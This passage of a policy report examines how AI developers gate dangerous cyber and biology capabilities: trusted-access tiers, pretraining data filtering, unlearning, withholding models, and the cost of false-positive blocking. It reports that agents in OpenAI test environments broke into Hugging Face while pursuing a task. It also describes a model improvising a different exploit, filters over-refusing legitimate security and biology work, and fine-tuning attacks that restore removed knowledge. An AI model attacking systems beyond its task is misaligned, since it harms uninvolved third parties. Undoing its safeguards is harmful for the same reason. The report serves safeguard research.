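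Both tiers are open to individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI verifies their identity, limits them to approved uses, monitors what they do and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that the model solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of intermittent work. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it may not be typical.

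### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

The rating was based partly on tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard tools. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but experts then found that the copy of the browser used in the test lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

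Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model remembered some of the flaws from training. On one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then tested it on 20 flaws made public after its training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

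Irregular, an AI security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is some evidence against the Critical rating, which concerns hardened systems, though AISI's Zero Energy test three months later supports the rating.

OpenAI released Astra to everyone but did not give every user all of its cyber capabilities. It blocks the general public from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from developing attacks that chain several flaws together. Astra is trained to refuse many such requests, and a two-stage filter, similar in design to Anthropic's, blocks high-risk answers about cybersecurity and biology.

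Some users get less help from a model than the general public does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, which it can make stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally help with. OpenAI can also watch such an account more closely, suspend it, or invite its owner to apply for trusted access. The invitation matters because a defender's ordinary work can look suspicious.

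A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first, and Daybreak Blue members were to follow in phases. The table shows how many requests the models completed in OpenAI's tests at each level of access. "Demonstration attacks" prove that a flaw is real. Dashes mark combinations for which OpenAI gave no figure.

| Model and access | Demonstration attacks | Practice intrusions | Advanced offensive requests |
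|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | – | – | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, general public | 2.4% | 7.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% | 3.5% |

With Blue access, both general models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws. The public version of Astra completed slightly fewer of the offensive tasks than Sol, although Astra is the more capable model. A defender without Blue access will almost always fail to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI acknowledged before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that this would delay some businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems.

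### What GPT-6 Cyber added

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for Daybreak Red. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI says the model finds and confirms exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

OpenAI had a particular reason to work on those limits, because in July agents in its own test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. Checking users does not prevent this kind of failure, because a trustworthy user can give a legitimate task to a model that then attacks the wrong system. OpenAI built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into. According to Riley, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no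 violations.

GPT-6 Cyber also has a Critical rating. OpenAI reports that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, and it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high-severity. Irregular considered the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks.

Even within Red, only selected customers could use the model at first, and by default their software had to connect from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the limit to concern that the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks. At the same time, it offered Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers.

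### Objections to choosing users

Under these programmes, a private company decides who may do certain kinds of security or medical research. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' know-your-customer checks. Banks verify who holds each account, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer, and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison makes the checks seem less strange, but banks follow government rules under a regulator's supervision, whereas AI companies have mostly written their own rules.

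OpenAI has claimed that objective criteria, such as identity checks, let it avoid arbitrary choices about who gets access. These criteria do help, since a company can't easily manipulate a passport check to favour a friend. But a passport doesn't show that someone's work is legitimate, so OpenAI still has to judge the proposed use. It also chose the first GPT-6 Cyber customers itself.

Anthropic publishes the evidence it asks for, so applicants can see what they lack, and those it turns down can apply again after seven days. But meeting the published requirements doesn't guarantee approval for Red Team Access, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

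A second objection is that large companies benefit most. Glasswing's first members included some of the world's richest technology firms, several of which sell security products. Axios lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. A small competitor still waiting for approval has nothing comparable to sell.

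Anthropic argues that its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers worldwide can target, so repairing them protects many other people. OpenAI argues that advanced defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in a few hands. Both companies subsidise smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Prices have also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, once participants had used up their credits, to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

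Some of this help has reached small projects. OpenAI's programme for open-source software has examined 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. But help with their own software doesn't enable maintainers to sell a competing security service. Money also doesn't help a new firm that can't yet prove its record.

Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, so an independent researcher who develops exploits can't get Red Team Access, however strong their record, unless they apply through an organisation. The rule makes some sense because an organisation can require background checks, control its staff's devices and have someone in authority approve each test in advance. OpenAI accepts individuals in both tiers of Daybreak, which suggests that restricting by user doesn't require excluding individuals.

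For researchers abroad, access may depend on their country. OpenAI says in its system card that it is taking further steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions, which could shut out honest defenders along with attackers. Anthropic has members in many countries, but the US government takes part in reviewing its highest tier, and US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Foreign users benefit when a Glasswing member repairs a browser or operating system they use. But that is little help with software written for one country's hospitals or tax office, which only that country's specialists may have a reason to examine.

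## The case for removing the capability or withholding the model

Filters and identity checks leave the dangerous capability in the model's weights. People who distrust these safeguards argue that a single failure is therefore enough to release it, whether a theft, a jailbreak or an employee's wrong setting on an account. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company had made its model very difficult to jailbreak, but acknowledged that only one bad actor would need to get through to cause a catastrophe.

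The potential harm has grown since then. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking biological or chemical weapons. The public product, Fable 5, has the same weights. Some critics of server-side restriction would therefore keep the capability out of the weights, and others would withhold the model until its safeguards are ready.

### How data filtering works

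A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. If the developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject from the collection, the model has much less material for learning about that subject.

The developer decides what to remove and gathers examples of harmful and harmless documents. It trains a classifier on these examples, scores every document in the training collection with it, and drops those that score above a threshold. It replaces them with other text to keep the amount of training the same, then trains the model from scratch on the filtered collection. To measure the filter's effect, researchers train a second model on unfiltered text and compare the two on the dangerous subject, on closely related harmless subjects, and on everything else.

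Setting the threshold for removing training data involves the same trade-off as setting a filter on a server, but mistakes take longer to correct. A developer that removes too much has to train the model further or start again.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Several of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, argues that the many known jailbreaks show how fragile refusal training and input filters are.

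The researchers filtered the training documents in two stages. First, they had a language model list keywords from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, more than 8% of the total.

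The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. So they threw out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

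O'Brien and colleagues next tested whether retraining could restore the missing knowledge. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, but it restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

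Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information once the researchers supplied it. Given the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the filtered models answered questions on dangerous subjects well. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Ten thousand steps of retraining is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation for such an attack costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, because the test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the provider lets them, so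 resistance to retraining matters mostly after a theft. A group able to steal a leading model's weights could probably afford to retrain it, though they would still need suitable data, and a larger model would cost more to retrain.

### Anthropic's experiment and later work

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and reported a 33% fall in harmful capability, measured as the model's lead over guessing. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filtered model kept about two-thirds of that lead. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment can't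 show how well filtering would work on a model that knows a lot.

The experiment did show how easily a developer can misjudge a filter. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons test than the unfiltered model, whereas filtering with the smaller classifier alone gave the 33% reduction. Chen and colleagues suspect the large model did worse than expected because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

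Filtering whole documents also discards useful text, because a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise useful document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder. Models small enough for academic experiments can't do much that is dangerous, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

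Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After the stricter kind of token filtering, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did no better than one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, lost a little ability in biology, and lost none in other subjects. Filtering worked better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend may not continue, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. Even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective.

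Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model. Most of those sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

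### Why unlearning has done worse

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it does badly on the dangerous material but keeps its other abilities. In RMU, a widely used method, the developer pushes the model's activations towards random values whenever the model reads text on the unwanted subject. Unlearning is far cheaper than training a new model.

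It tends to hide knowledge without removing it, however. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After fine-tuning on just 400 examples of ordinary instructions, attacks on the model succeeded about 40% of the time. Filtering lasts longer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia and then measured how much biology text it took to bring the subject back:

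| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Confining biology to weights that the developer then deletes | 92 million |

Common tests have made unlearning look better than it is. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), they check for side effects mainly on subjects far from the deleted one, so they can miss severe damage to closely related safe knowledge. They can also pass a method that only suppresses the model's answers without removing the knowledge. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", recommends a stricter test that applies harmless fine-tuning to both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data. If the knowledge returns in the unlearned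 model but does not appear in the other, it was never removed.

### What removal would cost legitimate users

The main objection to removal is that it affects everyone. Even a vaccine researcher with a verified identity gets no help from a model that never learned virology. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

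One answer is to store the sensitive knowledge separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. The part of the layer they modified then works like this:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if the provider switches its module on and 0 if not. During training, text on virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.

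Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run gave almost the same results as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. When half the training text had no labels, switching the modules off also removed more of the targeted capabilities than filtering did. The model then performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

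The largest of these models had 5 billion weights. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would perform dangerous tasks. Changing an m from 0 to 1 restores the capability, so a wrong setting or the theft of the complete weights would still release it. A jailbreak can't turn a module on, though, because users control only the text they send.

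### Missing facts and general skills

The *Deep Ignorance* result on supplied information raises a second objection, since many models can now search the web for what they don't know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a dangerous document through a search tool could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This reply is convincing when the document contains the whole answer, but less so when the hard part is combining many papers into a plan, where a strong model helps most.

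The ability to carry out cyberattacks is the hardest to remove. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, which describes much of the knowledge about particular pathogens. But finding flaws in software draws on the same understanding of code as writing or repairing it, so a developer could delete every article about hacking and still have a model that is good at finding flaws.

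According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was better than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at cyber tasks, so the attempt may have had some effect.

Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, but it surpassed Opus 4.8 on them, probably because it was a better model in general. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds flaws at close to the rate of Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to Fable 5 in general intelligence, so a difference in overall ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Developers may be able to limit a model's ability to write attacks to some extent by leaving out offensive training, but skill at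 finding flaws seems to come with skill at programming. Anthropic did not rely on this alone and also put cyber classifiers around Opus 5.

### Withholding Mythos Preview

If a developer can't separate a dangerous skill from a useful one, it can withhold the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities, and Anthropic planned to use what it learned to guide the release of later models and their safeguards.

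The company wanted to try new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7, released about a week later, was the first of these. People who hold this view therefore object to releasing a model while its filters are unfinished, but they may have nothing against filters themselves.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, arguing that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card a supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The closest precedent he found was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back in 2019 and which turned out to be harmless. Sceptics can cite it as a reason to distrust such warnings, but Mowshowitz thought the cases differed because OpenAI had acted on a general worry, while Anthropic had found specific flaws.

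Other criticism concerned how Anthropic made the decision. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required it to withhold the model. Some critics concluded that the policy had failed, since it would have allowed the release of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous. Others replied that the policy covers different risks and that a company may be more careful than its rules require. The critics have a point about future cases, because a decision that no rule requires is easier to reverse under commercial pressure.

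Outsiders also had little way to check the company's judgement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about the model, the first time it had issued such a document without selling the model. Most researchers could read about the tests but not repeat them. Withholding a model also leaves the capability with its developer. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic could, in theory, have exploited the flaws it found. Someone could still steal the weights. The public also loses all the model's harmless uses while it stays private.

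### Combining the two approaches

Many people who favour removal also want controls on the server, because the two fail in different circumstances. Data filtering can't stop a user from pasting in a dangerous paper, but a classifier on the server can check the paper along with the request. If someone steals the weights, the classifier is useless, but the model still lacks the knowledge until the thief retrains it. Rathi and Radford add that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a classifier more text to check. In their experiments, token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the models with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

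Developers could also serve verified users by combining removal with restricted access. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing material, which would cost much less than starting again. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping dual-use information out of the model and giving trusted users access to a separate database that contains it. The provider could withdraw that access at any time, and someone who stole only the weights would not get the database.

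How much to rely on each method may depend on the danger. In biology, a developer can remove a lot of specialised knowledge from the model and use server-side controls to catch attempts to put it back. It can't similarly remove the knowledge behind cyberattacks without making the model worse at programming, so there it has to rely mainly on server-side controls and on delaying the release until they work.

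## The case for restricting less, and what blocking costs legitimate users

Filters, user checks and the removal of training data try to stop dangerous help at its source, which some researchers think is usually the wrong place. They would let more requests through and focus on defending the places where an attacker has to use the result, such as an inbox, an unpatched server or a company that makes DNA to order. They argue that a provider knows too little about a request to judge it well, and that its mistakes fall mostly on people who mean no harm.

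### What the text of a request leaves out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their first example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is harmful, and the attacker doesn't need to show it to the model. A manager chasing a late report could ask for much the same email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model can refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write any emails. They didn't doubt the threat, since models in their own small tests wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people.

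Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can mislead people with true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A user could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. In biology, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist has to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it gave no help.

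None of these misuses requires a jailbreak, so better protection against jailbreaks would not prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about safety training, but a filter on the server has the same difficulty because it reads the same text. Their argument applies less to the provider's other controls, because an identity check adds information about the person and a later review covers many requests at once.

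Narayanan and Kapoor favour reviewing an account's history, which they consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to go on and sometimes evidence of a real attack. They suggest that anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight one, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Someone who accepts their argument could therefore want both weaker filters and closer monitoring. They also noted that developers had published too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked.

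Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model needs no context to refuse. The essay originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still refuse to produce any nude images, and many do, because this blocks relatively little valuable use, far less than refusing to write any emails would.

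A provider that lacks context can still block a whole category of requests if it is willing to block the harmless ones too, as Anthropic did with almost all of biology when it launched Fable 5. The dispute is then about whether blocking the category is worth losing those harmless requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either doesn't help anyone choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written that training models to refuse was not useless.

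Some of the essay's factual premises hold up less well now than they did in 2024. It argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a weapon were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is the company's own assessment, and such a person would still need a laboratory, but the help described goes well beyond finding information faster.

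Their view of cyber risk is also dated. Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own finding that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. They also wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack from start to finish, so that others could prepare. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that AI can now do this, at least on a simulated network with no active defenders. The point about missing context still holds, however, because even a more capable model can't tell from the wording of an email what the attachment will do.

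### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, attackers will eventually get such models, and society will need to be able to withstand their use, which the three call resilience. They want a broad set of defences, with model alignment as only one part, and consider resilience the most neglected part today. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, which leaves room for temporary restrictions.

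Email security is the simplest example of a defence outside the model. The recipient's mail system can scan an attachment and compare a link with lists of known malicious addresses. This gives it information that the model lacked, and it works equally well on emails that people write themselves. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, such scanners have gradually become fairly good over a couple of decades.

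In software, the equivalent is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Once users install a repair, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whichever model they have. Mozilla has scanned its Firefox browser with successive Claude models throughout 2026. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), found that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Grinstead's comments suggest that repair makes progress, but also that a defender without the newest model would leave flaws for someone else to find. That is a reason to restrict defenders less, and also to delay attackers' access while the repairs continue.

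DNA-synthesis screening is one defence against biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. Someone with a good plan from an AI model may still need to order DNA. But screening protects little if the customer can use a supplier that skips it.

Some defences would be worth having even if AI posed no danger. A commenter on the 2024 essay gave the examples of better ventilation in buildings and pandemic preparation, which would also protect people from natural diseases.

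Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences of this kind place a burden on the rest of society. For example, because any image or video may now come from an AI model, everyone has to work harder to check what is real. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear part of this burden because they profit from the models, but know of no legal tool to make them do so. A filter at least makes the developer pay for the computation, but it also burdens the users it blocks by mistake.

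### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones. The filter blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

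The numbers are invented, though 0.05% is also the share of traffic that Anthropic's combined probe and classifier flagged in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general formula is:

share of blocked exchanges that are harmful = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, t is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. In the example r is 0.00001, so the result is about 1.9%. Raising t from 95% to 100% would stop only five more harmful exchanges and hardly change the result. Lowering f makes a much larger difference:

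| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the share of harmful requests, here 1 in 100,000. The alternative is to filter traffic where harmful requests are more common. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges were harmful, the original filter would stop 9,500 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. This is one reason to apply stricter filters to accounts already under suspicion.

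Performance in a company's own tests may not carry over to real use. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It failed partly because it used a clue that appeared only after a doctor had begun treatment. Safety classifiers work differently, but a provider that tests them on artificial requests could similarly misjudge how they will treat real ones.

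False positives are not evenly spread, so a provider that publishes only the average rate would hide how much more some users lose. At a rate of 0.05%, an average user would lose one harmless exchange in 2,000 and might never notice. Suppose 1% of the 10 million exchanges come from security researchers and biologists, and these account for 80% of the false positives. These users would lose 4,000 of their 100,000 exchanges, or 4%, while everyone else would lose about 0.01%, a difference of about 400 times.

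At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions. This rate is per session rather than per exchange. A session can contain many exchanges, and a single fallback is enough to count it. If each exchange has the same independent chance b of triggering the filter, a session of m exchanges has a 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ chance of at least one fallback. With b at 0.05%, a session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of a fallback. For a session of 10 exchanges to have almost the same chance, b would have to be about 0.5%, ten times higher.

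Nobody outside the company can convert one figure into the other without knowing how long sessions were. Fallbacks also tend to cluster, since someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. The 5% figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to stop and dual-use ones that it meant to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A fallback also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

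### Complaints and corrections

Security researchers started to complain within days of the launch. Matt Suiche, of the AI security start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 (The Context, 2026). Another researcher had the same trouble when asking for a code review. Suiche thought the filter reacted to any word associated with cybersecurity. He was probably wrong about the mechanism, since Anthropic describes trained classifiers, not a list of banned words. But a classifier with a wide safety margin can look much like a word list to the person it blocks.

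Writing secure code is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want more of, but a programmer who gets a weaker model for asking about security has a small incentive to leave security out.

The cyber safeguards also affected work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, share the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal software blog (paddo, 2026), reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic, which built the safeguards, attributed the gap to them in a footnote to its own results. The tasks did not involve cybersecurity, so if that attribution is right, the gap is a rough measure of how much false positives reduce performance on ordinary technical work.

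Biologists had more to lose, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly their whole subject. Their legitimate work often involves dangerous material. Anthropic itself gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the organism the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. A filter that blocked help with isolating toxins could have blocked work on the drug too.

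Anthropic has since narrowed the filters several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer cyber false positives than Fable 5 had at launch; all users may look for flaws in source code |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

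The August update did little for professional biologists because dual-use subjects stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and pointed those users towards trusted access.

After the September changes, Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to interrupt security users than those around Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cyber tasks. Under that reasoning, users face more false positives as models improve, unless the classifiers improve faster.

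By November they apparently had. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing in Anthropic's apps. If nearly all the blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, the three percentages imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. The figures count all blocks, so they don't directly measure false positives. A filter could also block less by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they are, most of the blocks it removed must have been unnecessary. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised practice attacks), the writing of exploits and most biology research.

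These corrections weaken the complaint in one respect, because many of the early false positives came from an unfinished classifier and Anthropic could remove them within months. The remaining blocks are mostly deliberate. Better classifiers alone will not remove them, because Anthropic wants to block that work for anyone it hasn't verified.

### The refused requests at Hugging Face

A false positive does the most harm when the user has no time to work around it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, filters blocked requests that Hugging Face's security team sent to the models it was using to investigate.

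Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face first noticed the attack by using a language model to separate real warnings from routine entries in its security records.

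The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen keys and separate real damage from decoys. That meant sending a model many real attack commands and pieces of harmful code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests.

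Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The switch also kept the attacker's data and the stolen keys inside the company, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending both to it.

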